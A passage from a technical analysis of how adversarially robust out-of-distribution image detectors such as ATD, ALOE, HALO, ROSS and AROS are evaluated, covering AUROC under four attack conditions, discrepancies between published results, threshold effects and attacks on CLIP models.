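Reversing the scores doesn't rescue such a detector because, as noted earlier, the attacker would then target the reversed scores. With $g^{\downarrow}$ and $g^{\uparrow}$ again standing for the lowest and highest scores within the budget, the reversed detector's combined AUROC is

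$$P[\,g^{\uparrow}(Y) < g^{\downarrow}(X)\,] \;\le\; P[\,g(Y) < g(X)\,] = 1 - A_{\text{clean}},$$

with ties counting half. For plain outlier exposure, which has a clean AUROC of 90.6% with CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset, that is at most 9.4%. The ordering proof gives the same limit for both one-sided settings, so reversing any detector with a clean AUROC above 50% produces one that is below 50% in all four conditions.

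### Ways to report the results

The simplest way to avoid these mistakes is to report all four AUROCs. Readers can then easily recognise a near-constant detector by its poor clean AUROC, and can weigh the conditions by how often they expect attacks. In the TinyImageNet comparison, if an attacker reached a random tenth of the in-distribution images and a random tenth of the out-of-distribution images, the mixture formula derived earlier would give HALO an AUROC of 58.0% and OSAD 49.4%, although OSAD is ahead when every image is attacked.

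Subtracting 50 from each AUROC gives a constant detector a score of zero. OSAD's four figures become +0.7, −5.9, −6.0 and −12.5 points, and HALO's become +10.9, −3.2, −3.7 and −16.6. Both detectors have negative scores under attack, so they do worse than one that ignores its input. The sign is needed because without it an AUROC of 0% would look as good as one of 100%. The subtraction doesn't change any ranking, so OSAD still beats HALO in the combined setting.

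Neither format shows what happens at other budgets. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends plotting a classifier's accuracy against the budget, up to the point where the attack succeeds on every input. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) shows that classifiers' rankings can change with the budget. 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places under Euclidean limits, and all ten ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two under limits on each pixel value.

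Curves for OOD detectors cross too. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, HALO leads at every budget in all three attacked settings, except that ATOM is slightly ahead when the OOD images are attacked at 1/255. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, HALO loses its lead when strong attacks target both sides. The ROSS noise sweep gives these AUROCs with only the OOD images attacked:

| Noise | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average height of the curve |
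|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 77.7% | 55.7% | 18.9% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 79.3% | 66.7% | 43.9% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 78.8% | 71.6% | 54.3% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.7% | 57.2% | 50.5% | 56% |

The best amount of noise rises with the attack budget, from 0.025 on clean images to 0.05 at 2/255 and 0.1 at the two larger budgets. The curve for the version with noise of 0.25 is almost flat and close to 50%, as it would be for a detector that barely responds to its input.

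The last column is the average height of the line that joins the four points. It is 56% for both the least noisy and the most noisy versions, although the least noisy is excellent without an attack and collapses under a strong one, while the most noisy is poor throughout. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Scionis and colleagues make a related objection to the area under a classifier's curve, which depends on the clean accuracy and so can't fairly compare models that start from different levels. They instead measure how far each model's curve lies below the best model's at each budget, and combine those gaps into one index.

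For OOD detectors, a line at 50% also belongs on the plot, because no detector can beat the constant detector's 50% in the combined setting once the budget is large enough. With a budget of half the colour scale, or 127.5/255, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The attacked ID image then scores at least as high as the grey image, and the attacked OOD image scores at most as high, so the detector can at best tie on any pair. At that budget, no detector that scores each image on its own can have a combined AUROC above 50%.

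## Why can the same method score 69 in one paper and 49 in another?

ATD, the discriminator-based detector from 2022, has three published results for what looks like the same test, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and both ID and OOD inputs attacked at a budget of 8/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues, who introduced ATD, measured a combined AUROC of 69.3%. Lyons Keenan and colleagues retrained it and got an average of 48.9%, or 59.1% with extra training data. Most of the difference between 69.3% and 48.9% comes from the choice of OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the only OOD dataset, the two groups' results are 38.0% and 35.0%.

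### Separating the causes

The 2022 average covers eight OOD sets and the 2025 average covers six. Four sets with the same names have results in both papers:

| OOD dataset | 2022 | 2025 retest | 2025 retest, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.2% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 47.0% | 40.6% | 52.3% |
| Places365 | 60.7% | 38.8% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.0% | 35.0% | 44.7% |
| Average | 59.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |

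On these four sets the original ATD averages 59.0%, 10.3 points below its average on the eight sets. Both averages use the same detector and attack, so the drop comes only from the images. The retrained ATD averages 52.5% on the same four sets, 6.5 points lower than the original. Adding SVHN and Textures, which only the retest includes, lowers the average by the remaining 3.6 points. By this count, the test images explain about 14 of the 20 points, and changes to the detector explain most of the rest. The split is approximate, partly because two datasets with the same name may not contain the same test images.

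Not every score fell in the retest. ATD did 21.9 points worse on Places365 but 5.3 points better on MNIST. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset, its combined AUROC rose from 13.8% in 2022 to 23.4% in the retest.

The attack probably didn't cause the lower figures. The retest used fewer attack steps, which should raise a detector's score, if it has any effect. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested ATD against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, and its average fell only from 69.3% to 68.8%.

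The training differs in several ways. According to Lyons Keenan and colleagues, ATD's original feature network was trained on extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images. These had no human labels, but an ordinary classifier had labelled the ones it was confident about. Other methods had no such data, so the main retest used a feature network trained without it. The auxiliary outliers also changed, from photographs of food to the more varied TIN597.

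ATD recovers 10.2 of its lost points in the retest with extra data, but the retest doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also changed the network design, trained for 400 epochs instead of 50, used larger batches and averaged the network's weights during training. With the same changes, HALO's combined average fell slightly, from 61.8% to 60.8%, and its lead over ATD shrank from 12.9 points to 1.7. The size of HALO's advantage therefore depends heavily on the training setup.

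To separate the causes, someone would have to train ATD with and without the extra data, keeping everything else fixed, and then do the same for the outliers. No one has published these experiments for the two versions of ATD compared here.

### How much do the auxiliary outliers matter?

In one experiment in *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) changed only the outliers used to train ATD and ALOE, replacing Tiny ImageNet with SVHN, MNIST or random noise. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset, detection became clearly worse, especially under attack. They conclude that useful outliers resemble the ID images in style and subject but don't belong to the same classes.

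Their own method, RODEO, makes such outliers. It looks up words close in meaning to each ID label, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds negative descriptions such as "broken screw". An image generator then gradually turns ID images into pictures that match those words, and a classifier learns to separate the ID images from the generated ones under attack.

The experiment shows that outliers can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how food photographs compare with TIN597. TIN597 is probably closer to CIFAR-10, so if the change had any effect, it should have helped ATD. The starting point also differs from that of the original ATD and ALOE papers, which used other outliers.

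Mirzaei and colleagues support the conclusion with a simple model. ID inputs follow a normal distribution around zero, test outliers follow one around a point $a$, and auxiliary outliers follow one around $a'$, all with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best robust classifier for the training data measures how far an input lies in the direction of $a'$ and sets its threshold halfway, at $\|a'\|/2$. If an attack can move an input by a distance $\varepsilon$, and $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $a'$, the error rates are

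$$\text{false alarms} = 1-\Phi\left(\tfrac{\|a'\|}{2}-\varepsilon\right), \qquad \text{misses} = 1-\Phi\left(\|a\|\cos\theta-\tfrac{\|a'\|}{2}-\varepsilon\right).$$

Suppose the test outliers are centred 3 units away, the auxiliary outliers lie in the same direction, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. If the auxiliary outliers are also 3 units away, the false alarm and miss rates are both 15.9%. If they are 5 units away instead, the threshold moves from 1.5 to 2.5, false alarms fall to 2.3%, and misses rise to 50%. The total error grows, as the theorem states.

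But AUROC ignores the threshold, and the scores themselves haven't changed. In this model the combined AUROC is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\|a\|\cos\theta-2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

which is 92.1% in both cases. Only the direction of the auxiliary outliers affects it. If they lie at 60 degrees to the test outliers, the AUROC falls to 63.8%. The theorem about distance therefore doesn't explain a lower AUROC. A second theorem comes closer, because it shows that outliers spread in all directions around the ID data protect against test outliers from any side, while a single cluster does not.

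### A second source that may not be independent

Mirzaei and Mathis also report combined results for ATD in the paper that introduced their detector, AROS. Their CIFAR-100 figure is 37.1%, close to the original 38.0%. At first sight, this confirms the 2022 result under a much more thorough attack.

The agreement is oddly regular, however. For ATD and ALOE, both papers cover CIFAR-100, Places365, LSUN and iSUN:

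| OOD dataset | ATD, 2022 | ATD, AROS paper | ALOE, 2022 | ALOE, AROS paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 38.0% | 37.1% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Places365 | 60.7% | 59.8% | 22.8% | 21.9% |
| LSUN | 69.0% | 68.1% | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| iSUN | 66.8% | 65.9% | 50.4% | 49.5% |

All eight differences are exactly 0.9 points, and the clean AUROCs are identical to the last printed digit. The clean figures would naturally match if both groups tested the same trained networks, but a stronger attack is unlikely to lower two different detectors' scores by the same amount on every dataset. The published papers don't explain the pattern, and without an explanation, these rows are weak evidence that the 2022 figures are reliable.

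Another problem with the same table in the AROS paper is that, with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the entries for ATD and ALOE on LSUN and iSUN repeat those for CIFAR-10. For example, the table gives ATD 68.1% on LSUN, while Azizmalayeri and colleagues (2022) measured 49.4%. Replacing the repeated entries with the 2022 figures would lower ATD's mean from 37.4% to about 35%. AROS has a mean of 74.0%, so the ranking would stay the same.

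### What MNIST does to an average

In the 2025 comparison, ATD has a higher combined average than TRADES, 48.9% to 46.1%. Yet TRADES is ahead on five of the six OOD sets. ATD leads by 61.9 points on MNIST and trails by an average of 9.0 points on the others, and the one large lead outweighs the five deficits. Leaving out MNIST reverses the order in two of the four conditions:

| Condition | ATD, six sets | TRADES, six sets | ATD, without MNIST | TRADES, without MNIST |
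|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.0% | 72.0% | 85.7% | 76.1% |
| ID attacked | 66.1% | 57.6% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| OOD attacked | 72.3% | 60.5% | 66.9% | 63.4% |
| Combined | 48.9% | 46.1% | 39.6% | 48.6% |

MNIST raises ATD's average and lowers TRADES's. On the digits, ATD has a combined AUROC of 95.5%, while TRADES is close to guessing even without an attack, at 51.6%. Both averages are correct, but an average over six sets is a poor guide to which detector suits a particular use. A defender who expects scanned digits should prefer ATD, and one who expects unfamiliar photographs and attacks on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs should prefer TRADES.

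Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD overfits to MNIST, a simple dataset, because its training with a generator is unstable. The 2022 results suggest another explanation. ATD takes its features from a HAT network, and those features may already separate digits from photographs by a wide margin. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, a HAT classifier that used the Mahalanobis distance, with no generator or auxiliary outliers, had a combined AUROC of 94.3% on MNIST but only 16.1% on TinyImageNet and 10.8% on CIFAR-10.

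Mirzaei and Mathis also blame MNIST for high published results, and say that testing on a group of datasets that includes it raised the reported robustness of ATD and RODEO. MNIST explains only a small part of ATD's high score. Without it, ATD's 2022 average falls from 69.3% to 66.3%, because MNIST is one of eight datasets and ATD also scores 93.7% on photographs of flowers. ATD scores higher on all eight than on CIFAR-100, where it scores 38.0%.

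Averages can also mislead when the competitor changes from one dataset to the next. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that HALO beats "the next best method" by 5.44 points on average in the combined setting. That figure compares HALO with the best other method on each dataset, which is TRADES on five datasets and ATD on MNIST. The single competitor with the best average, ATD, is 12.9 points behind HALO.

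### How much of ALOE's fall comes from the budget?

ALOE shows an even larger difference between papers. As noted earlier, its combined AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 91.3% at 1/255 in the original paper by Chen and colleagues and 28.7% at 8/255 in the 2022 retest. Results at other budgets show how much of the fall the budget can explain:

| Budget | Chen and colleagues | 2022 retest |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 91.3% | not reported |
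| 2/255 | 83.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 73.5% | not reported |
| 4/255 | 75.5% | 37.3% |
| 8/255 | not reported | 28.7% |

Of the total fall of 62.6 points, 15.8 come from raising the budget from 1/255 to 4/255 in the original setup, and 8.6 from raising it from 4/255 to 8/255 in the retest. The other 38.2 points are the difference between the two papers at the same budget, 4/255, so they must come from something other than the budget.

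ALOE's clean AUROC also differed, at 98.3% in the original paper and 84.3% in the retest. The test budget can't have caused this gap, because clean results involve no attack. Comparing the clean figures first is a quick way to check whether two papers tested similar detectors on similar data.

One known difference is the training budget. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained every defence at 8/255, while Chen and colleagues trained at 1/255 for their main results. In their additional tests, Chen and colleagues probably raised the training budget along with the test budget, since their number of training attack steps depends on the budget. That would explain why their AUROC rises between 3/255 and 4/255, which can't happen for a single network under the strongest attack. The 75.5% would then come from a network trained at 4/255, and the 37.3% from one trained at 8/255.

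The OOD sets also differ. Three of the six sets in the original paper came from LSUN and iSUN, two collections of scenes on which ALOE does unusually well. In the 2022 retest, ALOE had combined AUROCs of 51.6% and 50.4% on these two, but averaged only 21.3% on the other six. On the three collections that both papers used (LSUN, iSUN and Places365), it averaged 41.6% in the retest, almost 13 points above its overall average there.

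Results can differ even with the same budget and OOD dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset and a budget of 8/255, ALOE had a combined AUROC of 17.0% in 2022 and 31.9% in 2025. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used GEN as the score instead of softmax confidence and retrained the network. The published results don't show how much each change affected the AUROC.

### Which conditions do papers report?

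Some papers give all four AUROCs and others only one or two of the attacked ones. In the table, "yes" means that the paper gives a separate AUROC for that condition:

| Paper | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, ALOE | yes | no | no | yes |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, ATD | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lee, Byun and colleagues, MixDiff | yes | yes | yes | yes |
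| Mirzaei and Mathis, AROS | yes | no | no | yes |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues, HALO | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stoica and colleagues, ROSS | yes | yes | yes | no |
| *TriScore*, main results | yes | no | no | no |

A summary may call any of the attacked columns "robust AUROC" or "performance under attack". Lyons Keenan and colleagues' results for ATOM, averaged over six OOD sets, show how much depends on which column it is:

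| Method | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | 77.8% | 79.6% | 61.8% |
| ATD | 66.1% | 72.3% | 48.9% |
| ATOM | 9.5% | 64.6% | 0.5% |
| TRADES | 57.6% | 60.5% | 46.1% |

When the OOD images are attacked, ATOM ranks third of the seven methods tested, ahead of TRADES. In the other two conditions it ranks sixth, ahead of only plain outlier exposure. A table that reports only one attack condition could therefore make ATOM look fairly robust or useless, and either result would be correct for that condition.

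Claimed improvements can also refer to different attacks. Stoica and colleagues say that ROSS outperforms earlier methods by up to 40 AUROC points when only one side is attacked, while Mirzaei and Mathis claim an improvement of up to 40% for AROS when both sides are attacked. *TriScore* reports that its detector never falls below 62% under "adversarial shift", but this figure isn't comparable to HALO's 61.8% in the combined setting because *TriScore*'s OOD class consists of attacked ID images.

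A missing column matters less when the clean and combined AUROCs are close, as they are for AROS. This method makes artificial outliers from the features of ID images, then trains a layer that moves features over time towards stable points, so that features shifted by a small attack should return. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, its AUROC is 88.2% on clean images and 80.1% in the combined setting. If the attacks were strong enough, both one-sided AUROCs must lie between these figures, by the ordering rule derived earlier. HALO's one-sided AUROCs on the same datasets are 66.9% and 67.5%, so AROS would be ahead in every attacked condition.

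This comparison of published systems can't show that the training method is better, because AROS uses a WideResNet-70-16, a far larger network than HALO's ResNet-18. The same reasoning is much less useful for ATD, whose clean and combined AUROCs on this pair, 82.0% and 38.0%, leave a 44-point range for the one-sided AUROCs. The measured one-sided values are 58.0% and 64.1%.

### What a paper has to state

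For another group to compare its own results with a published AUROC, the paper has to give at least:

- **The attacked side.** Each column should state whether the attack changed the ID images, the OOD images or both, and whether a high score means ID or OOD.
- **Results for each OOD dataset.** An average alone doesn't let readers remove MNIST or compare only the datasets that two papers share.
- **The budget in testing and in training.** This includes how the paper measures the size of a change, and the image size and colour scale at the time of the attack. In the AROS paper, for example, the pseudocode swaps the budgets that Mirzaei and Mathis give elsewhere for small and large images.
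- **The attack.** Readers need the quantity that it raises or lowers, the number and size of its steps, and the number of random starts.
- **The detector.** The network, the score, the auxiliary outliers and any extra training data can each change the result.
- **The origin of the competitors' figures.** The paper should say whether it retrained each method, tested a released network or copied published numbers.
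- **The variation between training runs.** AROS's combined AUROC on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 1.6 points over ten runs. Without such a figure, readers can't tell whether a lead of two points means anything.

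## What do these results say about a detector in use?

The AUROC that matters most to a detector's operator depends on who might attack the detector and why. An attacker who wants to make the system slow or useless needs false alarms, so the relevant AUROC is the one measured under attacks on ID inputs. The AUROC under attacks on OOD inputs matters more if the attacker wants the detector to miss an anomaly. The AUROC under attacks on both kinds of input applies to an attacker who can cause both false alarms and misses.

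Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe all three threats for a self-driving car that takes extra care in unfamiliar conditions. An ID-to-OOD attack alters the image of a clear road so that the detector flags it, and the car slows down or changes its route for no reason. An OOD-to-ID attack makes the detector treat dense fog or heavy snow as ordinary driving conditions, so the car keeps its speed when it should slow down. In the scenario they call "more speculative", an adversary could do both, which would make the detector's output hard to trust at all.

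In other uses, the main worry is usually missed detections. Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention medical systems that should detect unusual cases and moderation systems that should catch new kinds of harmful content. Azizmalayeri and colleagues add the detection of anomalous patterns in financial services.

Fog is a borderline OOD input. A stop sign in fog is still a stop sign, so a sign classifier should accept it, but the car's detector is meant to detect conditions that call for more caution than usual.

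### A test on traffic signs

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also ran the four conditions on images closer to the driving scenario. The ID images came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), and images of textures stood in for anomalies such as fog. The researchers shrank all the images to 32 by 32 pixels and attacked them with 40 steps at a budget of 8/255. ATD used its discriminator's output as the score, and the other methods used softmax confidence.

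| Method | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 98.8% | 4.8% | 15.0% | 0.4% |
| TRADES | 93.8% | 82.7% | 76.2% | 59.5% |
| ALOE | 91.5% | 77.6% | 73.5% | 53.9% |
| ATD | 97.9% | 92.2% | 92.5% | 81.0% |
| HALO | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 94.3% |

HALO loses only 5.5 points when both in-distribution and OOD inputs are attacked, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest it as a strong choice for real-world use. But the experiment provides little evidence about fog, because a texture photograph contains no road or sign and is probably much easier to recognise as OOD than a foggy road.

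The result also depends heavily on the ID images. With the same texture collection and budget, HALO's combined AUROC was 70.6% with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and 33.6% with CIFAR-100. Both tests used GEN as the score. On CIFAR-10, however, switching from softmax confidence to GEN changed HALO's average combined AUROC by less than a point.

Whether an attack does more damage on ID or OOD inputs can vary between setups. With traffic signs as the ID dataset, TRADES and ALOE did worse when the OOD textures were attacked. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and GEN as the score, both did worse when the ID images were attacked. An operator therefore needs to test both kinds of attack on data from the system itself.

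### What happens at one threshold

AUROC doesn't give the error rates at the one threshold that a deployed detector uses.

Suppose that ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and OOD scores with mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of ID inputs. If an attack can move any score by 1, attacking ID inputs raises the false alarm rate to $1-\Phi(1.645-1) = 26\%$, and attacking OOD inputs raises the miss rate to $\Phi(1.645-2) = 36\%$.

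| Condition | False alarms | Misses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5% | 9% | 98% |
| ID attacked | 26% | 9% | 92% |
| OOD attacked | 5% | 36% | 92% |
| Combined | 26% | 36% | 76% |

HALO reached an AUROC of about 98% on traffic signs when the attack changed only the in-distribution inputs or only the OOD inputs. The detector in this example has a similar AUROC and still misses about one OOD input in eleven.

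At this threshold, attacking both ID and OOD inputs gives the same two error rates as attacking each kind alone, because changing an OOD input can't affect whether the detector flags an ID input. AUROC falls from 92% to 76% because it compares attacked ID inputs with attacked OOD inputs, which a deployed detector never does. The lower figure still matters because it reflects how well any single threshold can withstand both attacks.

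An operator who expects attacks only on OOD inputs could lower the threshold to 1, which would give 16% false alarms and 16% misses. A threshold of 2 gives the same rates when the attacker targets only ID inputs. But if the operator chooses 2 and the attacker targets OOD inputs instead, the detector misses half of them. When the attacker targets both, a threshold of 1.5 gives 31% false alarms and 31% misses, and no other threshold gives a smaller sum of the two rates.

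### Why FPR95 doesn't settle the matter

FPR95 seems to fill the gap because it gives an error rate at a particular threshold. But that threshold depends on the test data, and an attack can move it. Take the definition in which the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted. In the example, attacking the ID inputs moves this threshold from 1.645 to 2.645:

| Condition | Misses at the fixed threshold | FPR95 with the threshold reset |
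|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9% | 9% |
| ID attacked | 9% | 36% |
| OOD attacked | 36% | 36% |
| Combined | 36% | 74% |

When the ID inputs are attacked, the detector appears from its FPR95 to miss 36% of unaltered OOD inputs. A detector that kept its threshold would miss only 9% of them but would raise false alarms on 26% of the attacked ID inputs.

Published FPR95 figures show signs of this resetting of the threshold. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset, HALO's FPR95 was 57.3% on clean images, 72.9% with ID images attacked, 73.2% with OOD images attacked and 84.0% with both attacked. If FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted, and the threshold stayed where it accepted 95% of clean ID images, attacking only the ID images could not have changed it. Under the other definition, FPR95 is the share of ID images flagged, and attacking only the OOD images could not have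 changed it if the threshold stayed where it caught 95% of clean OOD images. Under either definition, one of the two figures should have stayed at 57.3%, but both were higher.

The same reasoning applies to ROSS. Stoica and colleagues report that ROSS with GEN as the base score has an FPR95 of 45.8% on clean images, 58.4% with ID images attacked and 58.8% with OOD images attacked at 2/255.

Thresholds cause trouble even without an attacker. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that benchmarks often set a separate threshold for each OOD dataset, while a deployed detector needs one threshold for everything. They tested ODIN with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, using two different ways to choose a single threshold:

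| Threshold chosen using | False alarms | Misses on TinyImageNet | Misses on LSUN | Misses on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID images only | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100 as validation OOD data | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |

With the first threshold, ODIN misses half of the SVHN images even though its AUROC on them is 89.9%. With the second, it catches most of them but also flags almost one in five CIFAR-10 images.

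Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold from ID data or from OOD data kept out of the final test, and using it for every OOD dataset. For tests under attack, researchers could likewise choose a threshold on validation images, attacked or not, keep it for all four conditions, and report false alarms and misses separately.

They also propose AUTC, which averages the areas under the two error-rate curves as the threshold moves from 0 to 1. Detectors do better on this measure when their errors stay low over a wide range of thresholds. Unlike AUROC, AUTC changes when someone stretches or compresses the score scale, so a better AUTC doesn't by itself mean that a detector is harder to attack.

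### When the attacker reaches only some inputs

In the four conditions, either all or none of the ID inputs are attacked, and the same goes for OOD inputs, but a real attacker may reach only some of them. The weighted average introduced earlier covers an attacker who reaches randomly chosen inputs, a share $p$ of the ID inputs and a share $q$ of the OOD inputs. For example, the AUROC with only ID inputs attacked gets weight $p(1-q)$, the chance that only the ID input in a random ID-OOD pair has been attacked.

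The formula is exact for any score distributions and any attack, as long as the attacker chooses at random and each score depends on only one input. For a finite test set, it gives the average over all the random choices the attacker could make.

If an attacker reaches a tenth of the ID inputs and half of the OOD inputs, ATD's clean, ID-attacked, OOD-attacked and combined AUROCs on CIFAR-10 have weights of 45%, 5%, 45% and 5%:

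$$0.45 \times 94.3 + 0.05 \times 83.7 + 0.45 \times 86.2 + 0.05 \times 69.3 = 88.9.$$

The combined setting has little effect on this average, which would still be 85.4% even if ATD's combined AUROC were zero. But for attacked ID inputs compared with the same mixture of OOD inputs, the AUROC is only $0.5 \times 83.7 + 0.5 \times 69.3 = 76.5\%$.

Error rates at a fixed threshold mix in the same way. With the normally distributed scores above and a threshold of 1.645, these shares give 7% false alarms and 22% misses. The miss rate is more than double its clean value, while the AUROC falls only four points, to 94%.

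The formula fails if the attacker chooses targets carefully. In the invented example with three photographs and three handwritten digits, the clean AUROC is 88.9%, and attacking all the digits lowers it to 55.6%. If the attacker can alter only one digit, the formula gives 77.8%, which is the average over the three choices. Attacking the digit that scored 0.4 lowers the AUROC to 66.7%, while attacking the one that scored 0.9 leaves it at 88.9%.

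It also fails when one input can affect another's score, as with OpenGAN's batches. If a tenth of a batch has been attacked, the scores of the other images may change too, and tests that attack either all of the images or none don't measure those scores.

*Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly detection, describes a related effect called masking. A cluster of unusual points can pull a detector's estimate of the normal mean and spread towards itself, so another anomaly no longer stands out. In the survey's example, a detector keeps updating its threshold, and an attacker feeds it data that pass as normal but gradually shift the threshold until a real attack gets through. The formula and a test at a fixed threshold don't cover this, because the attacker changes the detector's later decisions as well as the inputs.

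### Is an attack on both sides realistic?

The main argument against the combined setting is that few real attackers control both kinds of input or gain from both kinds of error. Attacking every input would require control of the whole camera feed. An attacker with that much control could probably replace a foggy scene with a recording of a clear road instead of adding a small perturbation.

Real attackers may not use gradients at all. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify a real attacker who computes them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders can't see the gradients of a deployed intrusion detector, that such systems aren't designed to take queries from outsiders, and that the features of network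 traffic constrain one another. Simple changes that need no knowledge of the model are more practical against these detectors.

This doubt applies equally to all three attacked conditions, so it is no reason to prefer those that attack only one kind of input. It is also weaker for image systems built on public models. In *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) point out that many systems use the same few downloadable models, so an attacker can guess which one is in use or attack a similar one.

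In one test, ID-to-OOD attacks were computed on two versions of CLIP, and the altered images were then tried on six others. The attack moved each image's features as far as possible from their original values, so it required no information about the system's classes or training data. The perturbation limit was 16/255, twice the usual one. With a threshold that accepted 95% of clean ID images, the six models wrongly flagged between 67% and 97% of the attacked images as OOD on average, depending on the task.

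The combined setting also matters when the two attacks come at different times, because the first can make the second more effective. In the example with normal scores, attacking the ID inputs raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 26%. An operator might respond by raising the threshold to 2.645 to bring the rate back to 5%. The detector would then miss 36% of unaltered OOD inputs and 74% of attacked ones (the reset FPR95 in the combined row).

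The combined AUROC is therefore more useful as a stress test than as a forecast. If the attacks are strong enough, neither one-sided AUROC can be lower than the combined one, so a high combined value is reassuring. A detector with a low combined value may still withstand a particular adversary.

### Attacks that start from noise

All four conditions start from images in existing datasets, and the attacks change those images only slightly. This makes the results easy to score, because a slightly altered image of a horse still shows a horse. But *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that such rules "do not capture real life security concerns", because a real attacker doesn't have to start from an image that the system already handles correctly. An attacker who wants the detector to miss an input can use any input that the system should reject.

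Inkawhich and colleagues tested one such case, which they call distal images. They started from random noise and adjusted it until CLIP took it for one of the ID classes. Let $v(x)$ be CLIP's features for the noise image $x$, and let $t(y)$ be its features for a description of the target class, such as "this is a photo of a cat". The attack looks for the change $\delta$ that maximises

$$\cos\big(v(x+\delta),\, t(y)\big) - \lambda \cos\big(v(x+\delta),\, v(x)\big),$$

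where $\cos$ measures how closely two sets of features point in the same direction, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. The first term pulls the image towards the class and the second pushes it away from its starting point. The attack took 500 steps and needed the name of only one ID class. It still limited the change to each pixel, but with random noise there was no natural picture to preserve.

They made 1,000 distal images for each of two tasks, recognising pets and recognising 20 classes from ImageNet. The detector's threshold accepted 95% of clean ID images:

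| ID task | Model under test | AUROC | Distal images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | used to make the images | 0.2% | 100% |
| Pets | different CLIP model | 79.6% | 69.4% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | used to make the images | 0.0% | 100% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | different CLIP model | 71.6% | 82.6% |

When the attacker had access to the model, the detector scored almost every distal image as more like an ID image than real ID images were. On a different model, the pet detector accepted more than two-thirds of the distal images, even though its AUROC of 79.6% might suggest that it was still fairly useful. The two figures are compatible, because if ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector that misses 69% of OOD inputs at a 5% false alarm rate has an AUROC of 79%.

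Neither the 2022 nor the 2025 protocol includes images like these among its OOD sets, so a high AUROC under attacks on OOD images doesn't show that a detector would reject them. The CLIP models weren't adversarially trained for this purpose, and the experiment didn't include HALO or ATD, so it is unknown how well those two detectors would handle these images. Stoica and colleagues list other changes that they didn't test ROSS on, including changes to an image's meaning, shifts produced by generative models and real-world corruptions.
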